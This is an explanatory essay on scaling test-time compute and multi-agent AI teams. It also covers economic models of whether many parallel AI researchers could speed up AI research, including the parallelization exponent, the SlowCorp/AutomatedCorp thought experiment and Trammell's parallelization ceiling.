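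Shared errors also weaken voting. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of r, the average of n attempts is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.1, 100 attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating this effective team size from a small pilot, using a formula with two constants. Extra agents keep adding independent evidence if one of the constants, β, is positive, but the total has a hard ceiling if β is close to zero.

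### Choosing among the answers

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognize it. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 65% of the time, but one picked at random will be right only 10% of the time.

Majority voting picks the most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time. On questions with many possible answers, voting can work even when most attempts are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered. It doesn't work for programs or essays, because two good ones are rarely identical.

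The alternative is a checker, such as a set of tests for a program. The checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about one correct answer and five wrong ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much the choice of method matters. Five inexpensive models each tackled 100 programming problems. The selection rules were the example tests that came with each problem, or the model's own judgment after reading all its attempts:

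| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Two attempts, chosen by example tests | 450 |
| Three attempts, chosen by example tests | 453 |
| Three attempts, chosen by the model | 376 |
| Three attempts, chosen by the model, keeping the first usable attempt if it fails to choose | 437 |

The last three rows use the same attempts, so the differences between them come entirely from how an attempt was selected. Letting the model choose gave worse results than making a single attempt, mainly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Selecting with tests also cost 12–49% less than using the model's judgment. In mathematics, where there were no tests, the model's judgment and voting did about equally well, with 186 and 182 correct answers out of 292.

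Some tasks don't allow repeated attempts, because an agent can't simply start again after sending a message or deleting a file. Yang and colleagues had the models compare several plans and carry out only one on 160 such tasks in simulated phone and web apps. The best inexpensive model's score rose from 49% to 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92.5% in a single attempt.

### When one long chain replaces exponentially many short ones

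*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of maze in which the solver has to find which of two exits connects to the starting point. The route has several stages, and at each junction the solver can take a short path, a long path or a dead end. A chain of thought with room for only the shortest route has to guess correctly at every junction, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of stages. A longer chain can go back and try another path.

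With five stages, a solver that chooses at random has a 1 in 768 chance of finding the shortest route on each attempt. By the formula above, it needs about 2,300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and each further stage multiplies that number by four. Small transformers trained on shortest routes behaved much like this random solver. A transformer trained on systematic exploration of the maze solved every test maze in a single, longer chain of reasoning.

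The researchers also proved a theorem about a maze with d stages and no dead ends, where each stage has a short path of l steps and a long one of 2l. When d is large, a solver that takes slightly more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. One that takes slightly fewer than 1.5ld steps is hardly better than a coin toss. A majority vote needs exponentially many of these shorter attempts to be reliable, while a single attempt about a third longer is enough.

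The theorem assumes that a solver can look only at points next to those it has already reached. Mirtaheri and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but have not proved that it holds for transformers. The doubling method described earlier could solve the maze in a few rounds, so the maze is not inherently serial. The theorem therefore compares long and short chains for one kind of solver and does not rule out a better parallel method.

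Three language models with 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern. They needed chains of roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped little when chains were shorter. Once the chains were long enough, using more tokens for additional attempts helped more than making the chains even longer.

A single chain of reasoning also works better than parallel attempts on tasks that require a model to carry out many steps correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on long sequences of simple steps. Chain of thought improved their results greatly, while majority voting with the same number of tokens improved them only slightly.

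### Long and parallel reasoning with equal tokens

Studies that give both methods the same number of tokens disagree about which does better on ordinary exam questions. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made three, six or nine separate attempts and voted on the answer. It also made the same number of attempts in sequence, each building on the earlier ones. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones.

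That gap amounts to 14 of the exam's 30 questions. On the science questions, the gap was usually less than five percentage points. Each attempt was also limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. Separate attempts may often have reached the limit before finishing, whereas a model working in sequence could continue where it had stopped. The results therefore show that very short attempts are a poor use of tokens, but they are weaker evidence about attempts with enough room to finish. The sequential method, which scored better, also took up to nine times as long because its attempts had to run one after another.

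Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, using three smaller models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Whenever a model ended its reasoning, the researchers replaced its stop marker with "Wait" to make it continue. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting among separate attempts was up to 22% more accurate than one extended chain.

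These models had to keep reasoning after they were ready to answer, which gave them many chances to abandon a correct result. A model that writes 16,000 tokens because it hasn't finished the problem doesn't face the same risk. Sharma and Chopra made the parallel attempts too short, and Ghosal and colleagues made the single chain too long, so both results can be right. Together they suggest letting each attempt finish naturally before using compute on more attempts.

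Longer reasoning can also be a sign of a wrong answer when nothing forces the model to keep going. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model to the same question. The shortest chains were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. The question's difficulty can't explain this gap, because the question is the same. But the extra length may not cause the wrong answers, since a model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to recover. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several AIME problems, the model's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, peaked and then fell.

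*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer reasoning does not reliably help with questions that mainly require knowledge. More attempts are also unlikely to help much if the model never learned the required fact.

### Reasoning that branches and merges

A model can also work on independent parts of its reasoning in parallel branches. Suppose a chain has 20,000 tokens, with 8,000 that must be written in order and 12,000 split equally among four independent cases. If the model writes the four cases at the same time, the longest path is 8,000 + 3,000, or 11,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second per branch, the answer takes 110 seconds instead of 200, with the same total number of tokens. This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 40% and four workers.

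*Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023), an early method by Xuefei Ning and colleagues, has a model write a short outline and then expand all its points at once. It produced answers up to 2.4 times as fast. The method suits a list of travel tips better than a proof, because the model expands each point without using the text of the others.

In *Adaptive Parallel Reasoning* (2025), Jiayi Pan and colleagues trained a model to decide when to start parallel branches of reasoning and collect their results. They tested it on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With about five seconds per puzzle, the branching model solved 75.2%, compared with 57.3% for a model that wrote a single chain.

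*ParaThinker* (2025) describes a model that works through the whole problem in several separate lines of reasoning, then reads them all before writing its answer. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights were on average 4.3% and 2.0% more accurate than majority voting. Eight lines took about 7% longer than one because the chip processes them as a batch. Writing the same tokens one after another would take more than seven times as long as the batch. The branching model kept improving beyond 32,000 tokens, the point at which a single chain stopped.

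### Small teams of agents

Agents can do more by dividing a task, using tools and messaging one another. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system found them by dividing the companies among subagents, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. According to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the system usually uses three to five subagents and cuts research time for complex questions by 90%.

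The Decoder reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent in Anthropic's internal tests. Much of this gain may come from using more tokens. *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems* (lawwu, 2025) reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a test of finding obscure information, Anthropic found that token count alone explained 80% of the variation in results. A better model also helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

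In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of a larger budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with up to four agents. In an independent team, the agents never communicated and a program joined their outputs. A centralized team had a leader, a decentralized team held discussions among equals, and a hybrid team had both a leader and discussions between the other agents. All the designs had the same tools and prompts, and a single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

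| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score and averaged −0.3% overall. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance.

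Financial analysis divides well because one agent can study company filings while others look at regulation and operations. The *Minecraft* tasks often take only a few steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages about the two.

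Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide because their statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in new cases, and decentralized teams did better than single agents on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The worst results in planning and web search came from independent teams, which had no vote or checker, so those results are not evidence against repeated attempts with a good way to choose among them.

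Questions that require several linked facts also favor a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions:

| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
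| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams did better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, and had nearly caught up at 10,000. Tran and Kiela explain that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full text it summarizes. But real models don't use long texts perfectly. When they replaced 70% of the words with random ones, a team that worked through the question in stages did better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela did not measure how long each method took.

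In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed one to five agents on 20 small programming jobs, varying how many jobs depended on earlier ones. If half the work is serial, Amdahl's law limits five agents to 1.7 times the speed of one. Teams with fixed assignments mostly stayed within such limits, with a median speed-up of 1.36. Teams that chose their own jobs had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent. Their members overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the necessary parts were ready. Their one advantage was that other agents could take over a slow agent's work. On the most serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens for a speed-up of only 1.13.

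### Teams of up to 1,024 agents

Larger teams can do well on large projects. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, asked agents to recreate five complex programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They had no leader, but claimed jobs on a shared list and merged their work into a common version. The score is the share of tests that the finished programs passed:

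| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | Not given |
| 32 | 26.5% | Not given |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | Not tested | 55.1% |

The first eight agents added little on average, and the last eightfold increase in agents on Pandoc added only four percentage points. Larger teams were also faster. On Pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by 60 minutes and eight agents by 90, while a single agent had not done so after two hours. Going from eight agents to 128, a sixteenfold increase, cut the time to about a third. Zhan and colleagues did not give the single agent a larger budget to match the teams', so their results show what extra agents can achieve in a fixed time, not the best use of a fixed number of tokens.

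*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of grouping a fixed number of agents. The 12 tasks ranged from designing structures to writing fast GPU programs. All had an automatic scorer, and each agent worked for 12 hours. With 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8–30%. The single team of 100 also did worse than a single team of 64 on all four.

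The reason is a trade-off between better attempts and more attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 100 attempts averages μ + 2.51σ and the best of ten averages μ + 1.54σ. On a task of classifying points in a network, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams' measured advantage was a little larger than this predicted gap of about 10 points. One big team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best.

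Other experiments also find that the largest team is often not the best. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that the largest crew of research agents never had the best result, although running experiments in parallel saved time at similar quality. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams usually did better, but three agents beat five with one model and five beat seven with another. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one agent shared their findings during a web search, and each copy's accuracy stopped improving once there were about five copies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on software projects, each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, though the total kept rising as agents were added.

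Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time. On the network task, agents working alone barely improved with more time, averaging 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that worked for six hours and shared notes scored about five points higher than one agent working for 12, using the same number of agent-hours.

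## Whether more researchers can replace faster researchers

AI companies have begun to automate their own research, and they could soon have far more AI researchers than human ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match human experts at this work, one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. How much this would speed up research depends partly on whether many researchers can replace a few very fast ones.

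### Why research divides badly

Two factories can make twice as many cars as one, but if two laboratories discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try about 9.6 different ideas and 100 will try about 63. A thousand will try nearly all 100, so ten times the staff will try only about 1.6 times as many ideas.

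Researchers can avoid duplication by dividing up the ideas, but this takes time too. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In one of his examples, three people have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so their manager adds two more people. One of the original three spends the first month training the newcomers, while the other two do two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people in the last month, so they still miss the deadline.

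By this arithmetic the larger team still finishes sooner than the original three would have, after 2.4 months instead of three. But Brooks pointed out that the team also has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what it has already done, and test the result for longer. Going from three people to five also raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from three to ten. Brooks summed up these problems in Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, although he called it an outrageous oversimplification. AI researchers would avoid much of the time spent training new members, because a new copy can start with everything the original knows.

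Even a perfectly coordinated team has to wait for some results. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this "serial causal depth" and notes that nobody could invent the transistor until others had discovered electricity. If each three-month experiment determines what to try next, a laboratory can run only four in a row each year, however many people plan them. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses when a huge project could speed up AI development, argues that money helps most when a field has several approaches to try at once and each gives quick results.

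### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually combine all these effects in one formula. If N researchers work at the same time, then:

pace of progress = constant × N^λ

If the parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If it is 0, extra staff make no difference, and if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the staff.

Suppose every researcher in a field becomes 50 times slower, and progress slows 50-fold as a result. To make up for this, the field must multiply its staff by enough to make N^λ equal 50, so N = 50^(1/λ). The answer depends enormously on λ:

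| λ | Pace after doubling the staff | Increase in staff that offsets a 50-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 50 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | About 180 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | About 270 times |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | About 680 times |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | About 17,700 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | About 310 million times |

Replacing a field of 1,000 people would take 270,000 slow researchers at λ = 0.7 and 17.7 million at λ = 0.4. But under this formula, unlike under Amdahl's law, some number of slow researchers is always enough.

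### Estimates of λ

Published estimates cover most of the range in the table. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from earlier studies that range from 0.10 to 0.85.

People who forecast AI progress tend to choose higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but say they know of no good evidence about it. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) gives 0.4 as about the harshest penalty in use, probably taken from studies of software engineering.

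One reason for the disagreement is that ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. A standard model in economics, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain in detail, includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(−β) × N^λ

Here A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as A rises. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so a 4% annual increase in researchers eventually gives 1.25% annual growth in technology. But λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28 give the same result. We can therefore estimate the ratio λ/β from a long record of steady growth, but not λ itself, which we need to predict the effect of a sudden jump in the number of researchers.

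It is also hard to count the researchers who contributed to a particular advance. One team of economists gave up on studying the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and the team could not add up the research behind them. Studies that use patents have a different problem, since a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Erdil and colleagues report that it is often impossible to rule out a λ of zero, because including the number of researchers doesn't make the model fit the data noticeably better. Poor measurements are a more likely explanation for this than additional researchers having no effect.

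Even a perfect estimate of λ for people might not apply to AI systems. When a field grows quickly, its new recruits may be less able than existing researchers, which lowers the measured λ. Copies of one AI system are equally able, so adding more of them would not lower λ in this way. But copies also tend to have the same ideas, so they may duplicate one another's work more than people do.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

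Since the data are so poor, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question with a thought experiment about three companies that do AI research. All three have the same total amount of computing, which the table measures in years of work by one H100 GPU:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
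| Their ability | All at the median for a leading AI company | A normal mix | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

The different times stand for different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people and work for one ordinary year with 10 million H100s. To them, the year seems to last 50 years and the chips seem 50 times slower. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff think 50 times more slowly than people.

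Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. If having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, they argue, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

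The numbers allow for each extra researcher helping less than the one before. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. With a λ of 0.7 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, each change in staff alters the pace by a factor of about three. The inference therefore rests mostly on speed and doesn't require 50 times as many staff to make the pace anything like 50 times as fast.

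The two steps might still differ. People lose time whenever they start a new task, so a week of work may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year's. The best few researchers may also matter more than the rest, in which case losing them hurts SlowCorp badly, while having thousands more researchers helps AutomatedCorp less. Greenblatt and Lifland respond by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. To them, a company of human researchers would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to people, and they would be wrong to expect little from it. People may be making the same mistake, unless there is reason to think human speed is close to the point where more speed stops helping.

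### Objections over experiments and computing

The first of readers' two main objections is that SlowCorp would fail for reasons that have little to do with slow thinking. It has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and it has only a week, which is normally too short for a large training run. AI companies have built their methods around the current balance of people and chips. A company that had always worked with few, slow researchers would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would still make slower progress than NormalCorp, but it's hard to guess by how much, and without that number we can't use the argument to estimate how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

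Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such practical difficulties, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times as fast. One reader replied that these difficulties had been the main reason for the intuition and were hard to set aside.

The other objection is that AutomatedCorp has little computing for each researcher. Its staff do 10 million researcher-years of thinking (200,000 researchers for 50 years each) with 10 million H100-years of computing. That is one H100-year per researcher-year, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and running the AI researchers uses about a fifth of it. If progress depends mainly on experiments close to the size of the largest models, AutomatedCorp can run no more of them than NormalCorp. Its researchers could choose and design the experiments better, but they would spend most of their 50 years waiting for results.

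How serious this is depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some methods first tested on small models, including the transformer, still work on the largest ones. Other ideas look promising in small tests and then fail. One reader doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models. AutomatedCorp could also choose to build smaller models, so that it could run many experiments near full size. By one estimate in the discussion, this would mean training with about 1,000 times less computation, equivalent to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

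Another reader suggested drawing future discoveries as a dependency graph, like the one in the first section. Nobody has drawn one for AI research, but the idea helps explain why people's guesses differ so much. People who picture a wide graph expect much more from extra researchers than people who picture a deep and narrow one.

### Thirty copies or thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden put numbers on the same question. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their model of progress in software is:

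pace = (speed × N^λ)^α × computing^(1 − α), all adjusted for how hard new ideas have become to find

With α at 0.5, thinking matters as much as the computing used for experiments. The 30-fold increase in speed multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. With λ at 0.6, the 30-fold increase in number multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together they give a factor of about 15. The company would need about 290 copies of each researcher to match the benefit of thinking 30 times as fast.

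In this model, scarce computing reduces the benefits of speed and of the number of researchers through the same exponent, α, so α does not affect how many copies can replace a given increase in speed. The figures in the earlier table therefore hold even if a 50-fold slowdown cuts progress by much less than 50-fold, as it would if computers kept running at full speed. By this formula, SlowCorp progresses about 11 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 23 times faster, ignoring differences in ability. These results are very close to Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses, but the match is weak evidence because α and λ are guesses too.

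The formula also assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for less computing, which is false if each advance needs a certain number of large experiments. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption important. They also looked at surveys of researchers and other forecasts, and chose a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. Starting from that range, they simulate AI improving the software that runs it, and estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year and a 20% chance that more than ten would.

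How soon AI reaches that point also depends on λ. The discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's 2023 model delayed full automation by five years with the model's best-guess settings and by two years with more aggressive ones.

### Trammell's ceiling

All these calculations use N^λ, which rises without limit as N grows, implying that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this can't be right. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build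 them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model, so that research effort counts only up to the amount that people currently know how to use at once. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, λ is 0.6, and the ceiling is 10,000 researchers. Expanding the field to a million researchers would make progress 63 times as fast under the usual model, but only four times as fast with the ceiling, because 990,000 of them would add nothing.

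The ceiling has two causes. First, experiments contain long chains of computation that more chips cannot shorten, as with the training runs described earlier. Second, researchers have to find plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine them. AI systems may be much better at this than people, because they can share code, records and even their whole memory of a project. Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling a lot in one jump, but after that it would rise only as fast as someone invents better ways to work in parallel, which he calls "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Another would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, on which engineers could test many changes at once.

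This matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software still faster. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

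Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates give an idea of how fast the ceiling would have to rise. In their model, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^0.25, so growth speeds up slightly. If a ceiling limits how many researchers can usefully work together, that number has to rise by a factor of at least 1.8 for every doubling of software quality, or growth slows down. Because 1.8 is close to 2, falling even modestly short of doubling could turn an explosion into steady growth. However, this calculation treats every improvement in software as extra copies. Some improvements would make each AI researcher faster or more able, and a ceiling on numbers does not restrict those gains.

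Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion, and hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a short, fixed time. The time limit helps to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how many more agents a group can use before extra ones stop helping. He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. If most of them work independently, people could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

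The previous section's experiments with up to 1,024 agents resemble the first test, and their gains did shrink as the teams grew. But those agents were rebuilding existing programs, so the results are weak evidence of where the ceiling is for research.

### Smarter researchers

Extra copies may be the least valuable benefit of better AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model, the improvement is worth about as much as having four times as many copies of the old model. They base this on small experiments and studies of human productivity. They also expect an AI that matches the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario they cite, forecasts a fivefold speed-up from AI systems that match the best programmers but choose research directions less well, and a 417-fold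 speed-up from systems that match the best researchers.

Most of that difference comes from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste is especially useful when computing is scarce, because researchers then learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this skill in AI systems and human experts. It estimates that the progress a model gets from a given amount of experimental computing doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, rather than the roughly 8 points assumed earlier. With the new figure, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 88% of simulations in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, up from 51%. This assumes that taste keeps improving at its recent rate for the whole forecast.

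*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about how far greater ability alone can go. In its model, if AI systems become more capable but no cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. The two results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much greater ability adds to each researcher's output. Only *TasteVal* bases its figure on a direct comparison with experts. That is a reason to give its figure more weight, but *TasteVal* measures only part of what makes a good researcher.

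Making copies more capable also doesn't fix the problem that they think alike. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of one model are currently much less varied than a human team of the same size, but he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

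### Earlier arguments about speed and number

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that an extra decade seemed much more valuable to science than extra people. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a distance, and the pattern could also mean that problems had become harder.

His more specific evidence comes from laboratories, most of which close at night so that people can sleep. This suggests that human thinking, rather than equipment, limits their pace, so faster thinkers would speed them up. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, use every minute available on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast would mostly leave them waiting for time on the instruments. Both equipment and human thinking limit AI research to some extent today, since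 companies run their chips day and night but also compete hard for good researchers.

Yudkowsky also describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against the public over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Communicating only in writing, they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. He had been reading their online discussions, which made the contest less fair. Yudkowsky blames most of the wasted effort in group work on poor communication and human institutions rather than on the nature of the problems. If he is right, λ could be much higher for AI systems than for people.

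He didn't expect faster chips to help much, because clock speeds had hardly risen since 2004. He thought AI would gain more from better algorithms, which could also reduce the number of sequential steps in a thought.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together achieve far more than any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer. Bostrom thought that speed would help most with long series of steps that must happen in order, and that a collective would do best on problems that split into separate parts or need many different skills. He also thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so it would not matter much in the long run which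 came first.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulated human minds, or ems, running on computers. He argued that an em's running cost would be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because the brain's work is so parallel that a faster em mainly needs more hardware working at once. Beyond some speed, delays between the pieces of hardware would make an em much more expensive to run. Fast ems would also find distant colleagues slow to answer. To an em running 1,000 times as fast as a person, a tenth of a second's delay would feel like 100 seconds.

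If cost is proportional to speed, ten ems at ordinary speed cost the same as one that runs ten times as fast. For research with a λ below 1, the fast one is the better purchase, apart from the loss of variety. Speed can be worth buying even when cost rises faster than speed. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and can double the speed of its AI researchers, but each then costs m times as much per hour, so it can afford only 1/m as many. In the simplest case, this multiplies the pace of progress by 2/m^λ, so the faster researchers are worth it as long as m is below 2^(1/λ). That limit is 2.7 at λ = 0.7, 3.2 at λ = 0.6 and 5.7 at λ = 0.4.

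The same rule applies to premium services that sell faster tokens. A model that writes twice as fast uses twice as many tokens an hour, so at λ = 0.6 the faster service is worth buying for research if it costs less than about 1.6 times as much per token. At λ = 0.4, that limit rises to 2.8 times.
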